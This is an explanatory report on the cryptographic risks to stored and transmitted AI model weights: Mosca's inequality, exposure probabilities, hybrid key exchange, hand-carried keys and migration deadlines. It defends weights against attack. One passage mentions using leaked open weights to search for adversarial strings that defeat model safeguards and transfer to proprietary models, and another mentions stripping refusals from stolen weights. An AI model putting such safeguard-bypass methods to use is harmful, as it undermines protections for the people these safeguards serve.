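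AI can give a developer more reason to trust a scheme while also making the scheme more likely to be broken soon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that ML-KEM has a practical flaw, and that an AI search would find half of all such flaws. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a flaw drops to about 5%. But suppose also that, if a flaw exists, people working without AI would have a 20% chance of finding it within ten years, and people working with AI have a 90% chance. The risk of a break within ten years then rises from 2% to nearly 5%.

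## How long must weights stay secret, and how long will their encryption last?

A small yearly risk that somebody breaks ML-KEM hardly matters for a secret that only has to last a year, but it adds up over twenty years. Most of the commercial value of model weights probably disappears within about a year of release, but personal data that the model has memorised can stay sensitive for decades. An attacker can record the encrypted file now and decrypt it later if ML-KEM is broken.

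### Mosca's inequality

Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that systems protecting long-term secrets need new encryption well before large quantum computers exist. The rule known as Mosca's inequality compares three periods:

- x is the number of years the data must stay secret.
- y is the number of years the organisation needs to replace its encryption.
- z is the number of years until somebody can break the old encryption.

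Suppose data must stay secret for x years, replacing its encryption takes y years, and the old encryption will be broken in z years. The last file under the old encryption is sent in year y and must stay secret until year x + y. If x + y > z, an attacker can read some of the data while it still matters.

Suppose a developer's weights must stay secret for five years after they are sent, and its current encryption will be broken eight years from now. If the developer replaces that encryption within six months, the last vulnerable file will stop being sensitive in five and a half years, before the break. If the replacement takes four years, files sent in the fourth year will still be sensitive when the encryption is broken.

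Real migration plans differ by at least this much. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their migrations up from several years away to the first half of 2027. An executive order from June 2026 gives US agencies until 2030 to migrate the key exchange of their most important systems and until 2035 to finish migrating everything, according to Matishak and Martin.

The inequality helps a developer plan for files it hasn't sent yet. If an attacker already has a copy, the developer can't re-encrypt it, so y no longer matters. For a file recorded in 2026, it makes no difference whether the developer finishes migrating in 2027 or 2035. The attacker will be able to read the copy while the weights still need to be secret if x > z, with both counted from today.

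### How quickly weights lose their value

Much of a model's commercial value comes from being better than what anyone can get for free. Once someone publishes the weights of an equally good model (an open-weight model), a thief has little reason to steal the older one. The time until that happens gives a rough estimate of x.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag between open-weight and proprietary models by finding the first day a publicly available proprietary model had reached each open-weight model's benchmark score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier open-weight models had similar lags when they came out, including 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B and 130 for DeepSeek-R1.

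Other measures give longer delays. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models' hacking skills for the research group Epoch AI and found a gap of six to seven months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on.

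These delays start when a proprietary model becomes public, but its weights need protection from the day training produces them. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Adding a few months for this to the longest measured delay makes x about a year.

That estimate could change. Anthropic and US agencies say some open-weight developers have trained on the answers of proprietary models. If the owners of those models managed to stop this, their lead might last longer.

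### Secrets that outlast the lead

A thief can retrain stolen weights to remove the model's refusals, so a developer might want to hide dangerous abilities for longer than it needs to protect its profits. But hiding them achieves little once a comparable model is public. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model only a few months behind leading proprietary models, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in one evaluation. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that a later version, GLM-5.3, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. For hacking, x may therefore be under a year. It would be longer for abilities that open-weight developers couldn't match or decided not to release, which might one day include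 help with biological weapons.

Training methods can stay valuable for longer, because a rival may reach the same score by a different or more expensive route without discovering them. The methods are mostly in the code, which developers usually revise from one model to the next instead of starting again. An encrypted repository copied in 2026 might therefore describe a data pipeline that the company still uses in 2031.

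Memorised personal data probably needs to stay secret the longest. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) recovered long, nearly word-for-word passages from companies' models, and in a few cases whole books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model is less likely to memorise a private fact that appears once in its training data than a famous book that appears many times. But someone who has the weights can search for such facts without usage limits or output filters. The risk is greater if a developer has fine-tuned the model on, say, hospital records. *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (Blanco-Romero, Almenares Mendoza and colleagues, 2026) puts the secrecy lifetime of health records at 25 to 50 years.

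Old weights can also help an attacker find flaws in new models. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used the weights of open models to search for strings of text that defeated those models' safeguards, and some also worked on proprietary models. An old version of a model may be even more useful for attacking its successor if the developer trained both on similar data. The old weights would then stay sensitive for as long as the developer runs similar models.

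A developer might limit some of these risks by deleting old weights, but there are reasons to keep them. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases for at least as long as the company exists, partly so that it can make past models available again. It needs to protect each stored copy for that whole period.

### The chance of exposure

Mosca's inequality treats z as a known number. Since nobody knows it, a developer can instead estimate the chance of a break in each year and work out how the risk accumulates. Suppose an attacker copies the encrypted weights today, together with the data key in its encrypted form. Let p₁ be the chance of a break in the first year, p₂ the chance in the second year if there was none in the first, and so on. For a secret that must last x years,

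chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₓ).

At a yearly chance of 3%, for example, a secret that must last five years has a 14% chance of exposure (1 − 0.97⁵). The table applies the formula to three secrets: a commercial lead that lasts one year, training code that stays useful for five, and personal data that stays sensitive for twenty. The yearly chances are invented for illustration.

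| How the developer encrypted the data key | Assumed chance of a break | 1 year | 5 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-3072, counting only new mathematical attacks | 3% every year | 3% | 14% | 46% |
| RSA-3072, counting only quantum computers | 0% for three years, then 6% a year | 0% | 12% | 65% |
| RSA-3072, counting both | Both of the above | 3% | 24% | 81% |
| ML-KEM | 0.5% every year | 0.5% | 2.5% | 9.5% |

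The quantum row implies a 52% chance of a break within 15 years, close to the roughly 50% chance for RSA-2048 in the expert surveys that Blanco-Romero and colleagues cite. The other figures have less support. If the weaknesses disclosed in December affect 256-bit elliptic curves, 3% would be much too low for a recording that relied on one of those curves alone.

A developer can also calculate an encryption scheme's security horizon, which is how long the scheme keeps the risk below a chosen limit. On these assumptions, with a limit of 10%, the horizon is about three years for RSA-3072 and about 21 years for ML-KEM. RSA-3072 would protect the commercial lead for long enough, but not the other two secrets.

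### Sudden discoveries and gradual hardware

After five years the first two rows of the table are almost equal, but the risks behind them develop differently. A quantum computer able to break the encryption has to be developed from today's machines, so weights that must stay secret for only one year are fairly safe from it. Progress is also at least partly visible, which gives developers some time to react, though a government could build a machine in secret.

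Someone could make a mathematical discovery tomorrow, or may already have made one. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found have always existed, so a recording from 2016 is as vulnerable as one from 2026. A developer that waits for news of a break may learn about it years after attackers do. A discovery can also bring the quantum date forward by reducing the qubits an attack needs.

A fast enough mathematical attack could also decrypt, almost at once, every recording that used the same scheme, whereas the first quantum computers would have to break the keys one at a time.

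The constant 3% in the first row probably overstates the risk from discoveries over long periods. Either a fast attack on RSA exists or it doesn't, and each year of failed searching makes it more likely that it doesn't. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a practical attack exists and, if it does, a 15% chance each year that somebody finds it. The risk in the first year is 0.20 × 0.15, which is again 3%. Over x years it becomes

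0.20 × (1 − 0.85ˣ),

which is 11% after five years and 19% after twenty, compared with 14% and 46% in the table. More than half of the twenty-year risk falls in the first five years. If AI systems search faster than people did, even more of the risk comes early, and a scheme that survives the next few years will deserve more trust than it does now.

### Recording a 2 TB transfer

The table assumes that the attacker already has the ciphertext. If the chance of that were one in ten, the 81% would fall to about 8%.

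Storing the 2 TB file for decades is affordable. Blanco-Romero and colleagues put cloud storage at about $12 per terabyte per year, so keeping the file for twenty years would cost less than $500 at current prices. Tape costs $5.25 per terabyte, or $10.50 for the file, and can last over 50 years.

To read a file captured during a transfer, the attacker has to have recorded the start of the connection exactly. In TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects most web traffic, the two computers first exchange about 2 KB of messages to agree on a key. The key depends on a hash of those messages, so an attacker whose recording has a single missing or altered byte in them will compute the wrong key. An attacker who starts recording a minute late may have almost the whole file but would have to break AES to read it.

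Gaps later in the recording do less damage. TLS divides the file into at least 122 million records of up to 16 KB and encrypts each one separately, so the attacker loses only the missing records. TLS can also change its encryption key during a long connection, but it computes each new key from the previous one, so an attacker who breaks the first key exchange can decrypt the entire recording.

SSH, another common protocol, can repeat the key exchange during the transfer. If the developer configured it to do so after every gigabyte, a quantum attacker would have to solve about 2,000 discrete logarithms to read the whole file, which would take 25 days at 18 minutes each. Repeating the exchange gives little protection against a mathematical attack that solves each logarithm in seconds.

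If the developer also encrypted the file before sending it, the attacker needs the encrypted data key too, which might travel over a different connection. Stealing a backup can be easier because systems often store the encrypted data key next to the file.

Getting access to the traffic is probably the hardest part. Blanco-Romero and colleagues leave its cost out of their model because it varies so much. An attacker might tap a fibre-optic cable, get help from a network operator or place equipment in a data centre. Redirecting internet traffic is cheaper, but it wouldn't work if the developer used a private line between its own sites. However, a developer sends a popular model to many data centres, and the attacker has to record only one of those transfers.

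### Evidence that anyone is recording

US law allows intelligence agencies to keep encrypted messages longer than readable ones. The U.S. Code's *Procedures for the retention of incidentally acquired communications* generally limit the retention of some intercepted communications to five years but exempt "enciphered" ones. NSA's *Section 702 Minimization Procedures* (2024), which cover surveillance of foreigners abroad, let the agency keep encrypted material as long as it is "subject to, or of use in, cryptanalysis". If the agency decrypts it, a further five-year period begins.

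The Venona project is a precedent. American codebreakers spent decades decrypting Soviet messages they had intercepted during the Second World War.

Official warnings about foreign governments have become more definite. *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023), from the NSA and two other agencies, warned that attackers "could" collect sensitive information to decrypt later. The White House's executive order of June 2026, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, still called this a risk, but by December the NSA said it was already happening. The NSA may have intelligence that it can't publish, but it also wants organisations to migrate quickly to post-quantum cryptography.

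Outsiders have found it hard to confirm such claims. In 2016, internet traffic from Canada to South Korea repeatedly passed through China, and in 2020 data from over 200 networks passed through Russia. Yuval Shavitt, who studies such diversions at Tel Aviv University, told Tech Monitor that their purpose is "beyond our ability to investigate". Robert Hannigan, a former director of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, said that stolen data is not labelled for later decryption, but called the threat "a sensible working assumption".

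This evidence makes it likely that some governments store encrypted data in bulk, though none of it concerns model weights. A government that stores data this way would have good reason to include a leading AI company's traffic if it could intercept it.

### Why not steal the weights today?

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, accepted that such attacks were plausible but thought intelligence agencies were much more interested in exploiting existing flaws in telecoms networks than in waiting for a quantum computer. His objection is stronger for model weights because they lose value quickly. An attacker who can bribe an employee or break into a server gets readable weights while they are still valuable.

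A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a model is worth $100 million to a thief at release, and its value halves every four months, the average lead that Epoch AI measured for proprietary models in early 2026. The weights would be worth $12.5 million after a year and about $3,000 after five years, too little to justify using an early quantum computer to recover them.

But an attacker can use both methods. A passive tap sets off no alarms, while a break-in may fail or alert the developer, who can then improve its defences. An attacker who fails to get a key may still steal an encrypted backup, and storing it costs almost nothing. If somebody already has a practical attack on the key exchange, the wait may also be short enough for the weights to keep most of their value.

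The calculation also includes only the value of using the model, not the sensitivity of health records in the training data or of code that the company still uses. Stolen credentials are a more urgent problem than recorded traffic for a developer whose weights contain no such secrets, but a developer that has trained on sensitive records needs to worry about both.

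## Which designs lose least when an assumption fails?

Nobody knows which assumption will fail first, but a developer can choose a design in which one failure exposes little. Suppose an attacker has recorded the encrypted 2 TB file and every electronic message about its key. The table shows what happens to the weights under six designs.

| How two sites share the key | Only 256-bit curves break | Only ML-KEM breaks | Both break | AES-256 breaks |
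|---|---|---|---|---|
| X25519 alone | Exposed | Safe | Exposed | Exposed |
| ML-KEM alone | Safe | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| X25519 with ML-KEM | Safe | Safe | Exposed | Exposed |
| ML-KEM with Classic McEliece | Safe | Safe | Safe | Exposed |
| AES-256 key carried by hand | Safe | Safe | Safe | Exposed |
| One-time pad carried by hand | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |

The security of AES is the assumption least likely to fail, so the first three columns matter most. A developer who worries about AES failing can encrypt the file a second time with an unrelated cipher, such as ChaCha20, under an independent key. The attacker then has to break both ciphers. At 2 GB a second, the second encryption takes about 17 minutes.

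### Two secrets, one key

The third and fourth designs are hybrids, meaning that they derive one key from two schemes. Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues, in *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3*, define the most widely used pair, X25519 with ML-KEM-768. It works as follows:

1. The client generates a key pair for each scheme and sends both public keys. ML-KEM's takes 1,184 bytes and X25519's takes 32.
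2. The server uses the ML-KEM key to make a 32-byte secret and a 1,088-byte ciphertext. It sends the ciphertext with its own 32-byte X25519 public key.
3. Each side now computes both secrets and joins them end to end, which gives 64 bytes.
4. Each side puts the 64 bytes through a hash-based function, along with a hash of all the messages so far, to get the AES keys for the connection.

Suppose the attacker can compute discrete logarithms and so learns the X25519 secret. Half of the 64 bytes are still unknown, and each of the 2^256 possible values for them would give an unrelated AES key. The same is true the other way round if ML-KEM breaks and X25519 doesn't. Stebila, Fluhrer and Gueron, in *Hybrid Key Exchange in TLS 1.3*, explain that this depends on one further assumption: the hash function's output must look random as long as either half of its input does. Ignoring small constant factors,

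advantage against the hybrid ≤ min(advantage against X25519, advantage against ML-KEM) + advantage against the hash function.

An attacker can read the 2 TB file by breaking either the public-key scheme or AES, so the advantages against the two add up and the envelope is only about as secure as its weaker layer. A hybrid combines two schemes so that an attacker has to break both, which makes it about as secure as the stronger one.

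Joining the secrets is safe in TLS partly because of the hash in step 4. Damodaran (2026), in *TLS1.3 hybrid implementation*, asked whether TLS should also mix in the public keys and ciphertexts, and Bas Westerbaan of Cloudflare replied that the hash of the messages already includes them. Kwiatkowski and colleagues warn that the same method may not be safe in other protocols. A developer who builds a hybrid to wrap a data key should therefore hash the public keys and ciphertexts along with the secrets.

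A hybrid doesn't protect against a fault that its two halves share. Both usually take their random numbers from the same generator, and if that generator is predictable, an attacker can work out both secrets without solving either half's math problem. If one of the two computers doesn't support the hybrid, they fall back to an ordinary key exchange unless the other refuses. A developer who controls both ends can configure them to refuse.

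### Choosing the second scheme

If 256-bit curves are weak, combining X25519 with ML-KEM-768 is no stronger than using ML-KEM-768 alone, but also no weaker. Under the previous section's invented figures, ML-KEM has a 9.5% chance of breaking within 20 years. If X25519 is certain to break in that time, the pair has the same 9.5% chance.

Suppose the developer pairs ML-KEM with a scheme based on error-correcting codes that has a 5% chance of breaking. If the two risks are independent, the chance that both break is 9.5% × 5%, or about 0.5%. They are probably not independent, because an AI system able to break one would be more likely to break the other. The true figure would then be between 0.5% and 5%. CIRG encourages such hybrids, which combine schemes with different mathematical foundations.

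The next table shows the public keys and ciphertexts that both sides send, and how long they take over the 10-gigabit link, on which the file takes 27 minutes.

| Key exchange | Bytes | Time on the link |
|---|---|---|
| X25519 alone | 64 | 0.05 microseconds |
| X25519 with ML-KEM-768 | 2,336 | 1.9 microseconds |
| P-384 with ML-KEM-1024 | 3,330 | 2.7 microseconds |
| ML-KEM-1024 with HQC-256 | About 25,000 | 20 microseconds |
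| ML-KEM-1024 with Classic McEliece (largest version) | About 1.36 million | 1.1 milliseconds |

The computation is also quick. X25519 and ML-KEM take well under a millisecond on a modern processor. Generating a McEliece key takes a fraction of a second, but the recipient can do it once and reuse the key.

Current software makes it hard to use McEliece or HQC in a TLS connection. TLS limits each public key to 65,535 bytes, and Stebila and colleagues point out that even the smallest McEliece key takes 261,120. An HQC key would fit, but the three pairs that Kwiatkowski and colleagues define all combine ML-KEM with an elliptic curve. A developer can get around this by wrapping the data key with ML-KEM-1024 and McEliece before the transfer, then sending the encrypted file over an ordinary hybrid connection. An eavesdropper who breaks the connection would then still have to decrypt the file.

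### The argument over hybrids

The NSA long preferred ML-KEM on its own. Entrust's *NSA Announces Update to Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0* (2024) quotes the agency as having "confidence" in its chosen algorithms and not requiring hybrids. According to PQShield's *NSA Updates CNSA 2.0 and the Role of Quantum Safe Algorithms*, the NSA accepted that, for practical reasons, some protocols such as IKEv2 (which sets up private network connections) might have to keep an older scheme alongside the new one.

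The main argument for using ML-KEM alone is simplicity. A hybrid needs more code, which can contain more bugs, and gives manufacturers more combinations to test. Once quantum computers can break the older half, organisations will also want to remove it, which means a second migration. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), a memo from the White House budget office to federal agencies, allows hybrids but calls them an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap".

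Supporters of hybrids point out that the new schemes have been studied less. For this reason, the NSA's urgency surprised Schneier (*NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, 2026). When Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE, one of the new schemes, on real web traffic in 2019, they used a hybrid that paired it with X25519, so the 2022 attack on SIKE did not expose those connections. A hybrid can also limit the damage from a bug in new ML-KEM software.

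In its December guidance, the NSA told anyone who needs a hybrid to follow the standard by Kwiatkowski and colleagues. Valsorda reads this as permission to use X25519 with ML-KEM-768, because that pair is the most widely available option and the NSA is in a hurry. But the standard also includes P-384 with ML-KEM-1024, both of which the NSA already approves, so the agency may have meant this one.

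For model weights, the case for hybrids is stronger. Adding X25519 to ML-KEM takes 64 more bytes, and most of the software already exists. Latacora's *The post-quantum right answers for December 2026* (2026) cites a Cloudflare figure that 73% of human traffic to its network uses post-quantum encryption. If the December discoveries do concern elliptic curves, X25519 would be a poor partner for ML-KEM. But the discoveries would also show that decades of study can miss a weakness, which is a reason to rely on two schemes.

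### Carrying keys by hand

A developer with its own data centres can avoid public-key encryption for its weights. It generates a 256-bit master key in a hardware security module (HSM), and couriers carry the key to an HSM at each site, perhaps as secret shares on separate trips. The master key then encrypts the data key for each new model, so the couriers don't have to return for each one. Someone who records the traffic has to break AES-256 to read the weights.

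This works best for a small number of sites. An organisation with 10,000 computers would need about 50 million keys if every pair had its own. That may be why Vought's memo tells agencies to avoid protocols based on symmetric keys. A developer that sends weights from one training site to 20 data centres needs only 20 keys.

If the master key never changes, a thief who steals it in 2035 can decrypt everything recorded since 2026. To prevent this, both HSMs can replace the key with its hash after each transfer and erase the old one. A thief who gets the current key can't reverse the hash to find earlier keys, but can compute all the later ones. The two HSMs also have to stay synchronized.

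The developer can combine couriers with public-key encryption. TLS 1.3 can mix a 32-byte key delivered by hand into the same calculation as the hybrid's two secrets. An eavesdropper who breaks both X25519 and ML-KEM still lacks that key, and using it adds almost no overhead to the connection. wolfSSL's *CNSA 2.0 Update Part 5* reports that the NSA told customers that keys shared in advance "may mitigate the quantum threat" but can be complex to use.

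Couriers replace a mathematical risk with a human one, since someone could bribe them or tamper with the HSM on the way. The system also still uses public-key signatures elsewhere, including in attestation and software updates.

### A 2 TB one-time pad

A one-time pad removes the dependence on AES as well, and its 2 TB of random key would fit on an inexpensive drive. The difficulty is in handling the pad:

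- **Generation.** The pad needs 1.6 × 10^13 random bits from a physical source, which would take about four and a half hours at a gigabit a second. Software that stretches a short random seed would bring back a hardness assumption. Intel's standard random-number instruction does this with AES.
- **Transport.** Both sites need a copy, and anyone who copies the pad on the way can decrypt the file later. A courier who can carry the pad safely could also carry the weights. The advantage of sending the pad first is that the developer can throw it away if anything looks wrong, before it protects any secret.
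- **Single use.** Suppose one digit of the pad is 7, and two versions of a model have 3 and 5 in that position. Adding the pad and keeping the last digit gives 0 and 2. The difference, 2, is the difference between the two weights, and the pad has dropped out. If one version later became public, the attacker could compute the other in full.
- **Destruction.** After decrypting the file, both sites have to destroy the pad. Ordinary deletion can leave data on a solid-state drive, so the safest method is to destroy the drive itself.

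The Venona codebreakers succeeded partly because a Soviet manufacturer had printed some pages of one-time pads twice.

The pad also doesn't reveal tampering. An attacker who flips one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted weights. A one-time authentication code can detect this with a short extra key and, like the pad, needs no hardness assumption.

A one-time pad doesn't protect weights in use, because a server has to decrypt them before it can run the model. Every data centre would also need its own pad for every new version, so 20 sites would use up 40 TB of pad per version. The method makes more sense for an archive, where the developer can keep the ciphertext in one vault and the pad in another, and a thief would have to steal from both. But if either drive fails without a backup, the weights can't be recovered.

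### Temporary keys and fewer copies

In TLS 1.3, the two computers normally generate new key pairs for each connection and delete them afterwards. This gives forward secrecy, which means someone who steals a server's long-term key next year can't use it to decrypt traffic recorded this year. If a data key is wrapped with a long-term public key instead, someone who recorded the wrapped key and later steals the matching private key can recover the data key.

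Forward secrecy protects against stolen keys but not against a mathematical break of the scheme. The recording contains the temporary public keys, and an attacker who can break the scheme can compute the deleted private keys from them. Forward secrecy also doesn't help if an intruder is inside the server during the transfer. Some programs reuse temporary keys to save time, and Stebila and colleagues note that this limits forward secrecy. An archive can't have forward secrecy in the same sense, since someone has to keep a key that opens it.

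Making fewer copies helps whichever assumption fails. Suppose each transfer of the encrypted weights has a 1% chance of being recorded (an invented figure). The chance that someone records at least one transfer is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%, with 30 transfers and about 5% with five. A developer that has promised to preserve old models, as Anthropic has, can keep one or two offline copies and delete the rest. Deleting copies prevents them from being stolen later but, like changing the key, doesn't protect a copy someone has already taken.

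### Why hardware is slow to change

A developer can limit future losses by replacing a weak algorithm quickly. In well-designed software, this means changing the settings. Vought's memo advises agencies to keep the choice of algorithm in configuration files, to use HSMs that support several kinds of key, and to make devices refuse outdated algorithms.

Hardware is harder to change. When a server starts, a chip checks the signature on its firmware using a public key and a small program built into the chip. Manufacturers make both permanent on purpose, because an attacker who could replace them could approve malicious firmware. If the signature scheme breaks, the owner can't replace them either. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, suggests asking suppliers before buying how they would change the algorithm, because the answer may be "you'd have to replace the board."

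Adding a new key is also not enough. Hurst explains that any device that still trusts the old key will accept a forgery made with it. Latacora therefore recommends starting with the devices hardest to update and planning how to retire their old keys.

Past cryptographic migrations have been slow. The US government told its agencies to sign their internet domain records by December 2009, but Hurst notes that some federal domains are still unsigned. The NSA has said that new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach all national security systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

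The most cautious choice for a part that nobody can replace is a signature scheme built only from a hash function, since it relies on neither lattices nor elliptic curves. Vought's memo describes one, SLH-DSA, as a "robust fallback" with signatures of tens of kilobytes, which is small next to a firmware file. Stern (2024) notes in *New FAQ for CNSA 2.0* that the NSA's rules allow another hash-based type, in which the signer must never use the same one-time key twice. A chip could also require two signatures from different schemes, so that an attacker would have to forge both.

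### Migration deadlines

The NSA's schedule is part of CNSA 2.0, its list of approved algorithms for classified and military networks. The list requires the largest standard versions, ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87. The executive order of June 2026 covers other federal agencies.

| Who | What has to change | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems, with critical ones earlier | First half of 2027 |
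| Cloudflare | All its systems | End of 2027 |
| National security systems | New purchases must use post-quantum algorithms | From 1 January 2027 |
| US agencies' most important systems | Key exchange | 31 December 2030 |
| US agencies' most important systems | Signatures | 31 December 2031 |
| US agencies' remaining systems | Everything else | 2035 |

The White House order sets the 2030 and 2031 dates, and Vought's memo adds the 2035 date. Otto reports the NSA's date for new purchases. Hurst says British organisations with valuable data or critical systems should finish their most important work by 1 January 2031.

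None of the government deadlines applies directly to an AI developer's private systems. But the order also calls for a rule that would make certain federal contractors meet US encryption standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030. Regulators have until 19 December 2026 to propose it. A developer that sells models to the government might have to comply.

Anthropic and OpenAI set their own date for moving to post-quantum cryptography, and nobody can penalise them for missing it. Replacing key exchange first would make sense, because any traffic recorded before then stays vulnerable. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) reports that Cloudflare is following this order. The company already uses post-quantum key exchange for most visitors and aims to be ready to issue a new kind of certificate by the end of March 2027.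 AI developers can change their own software on this timetable, but they depend on chip makers to replace the attestation keys in the processors that run their models.
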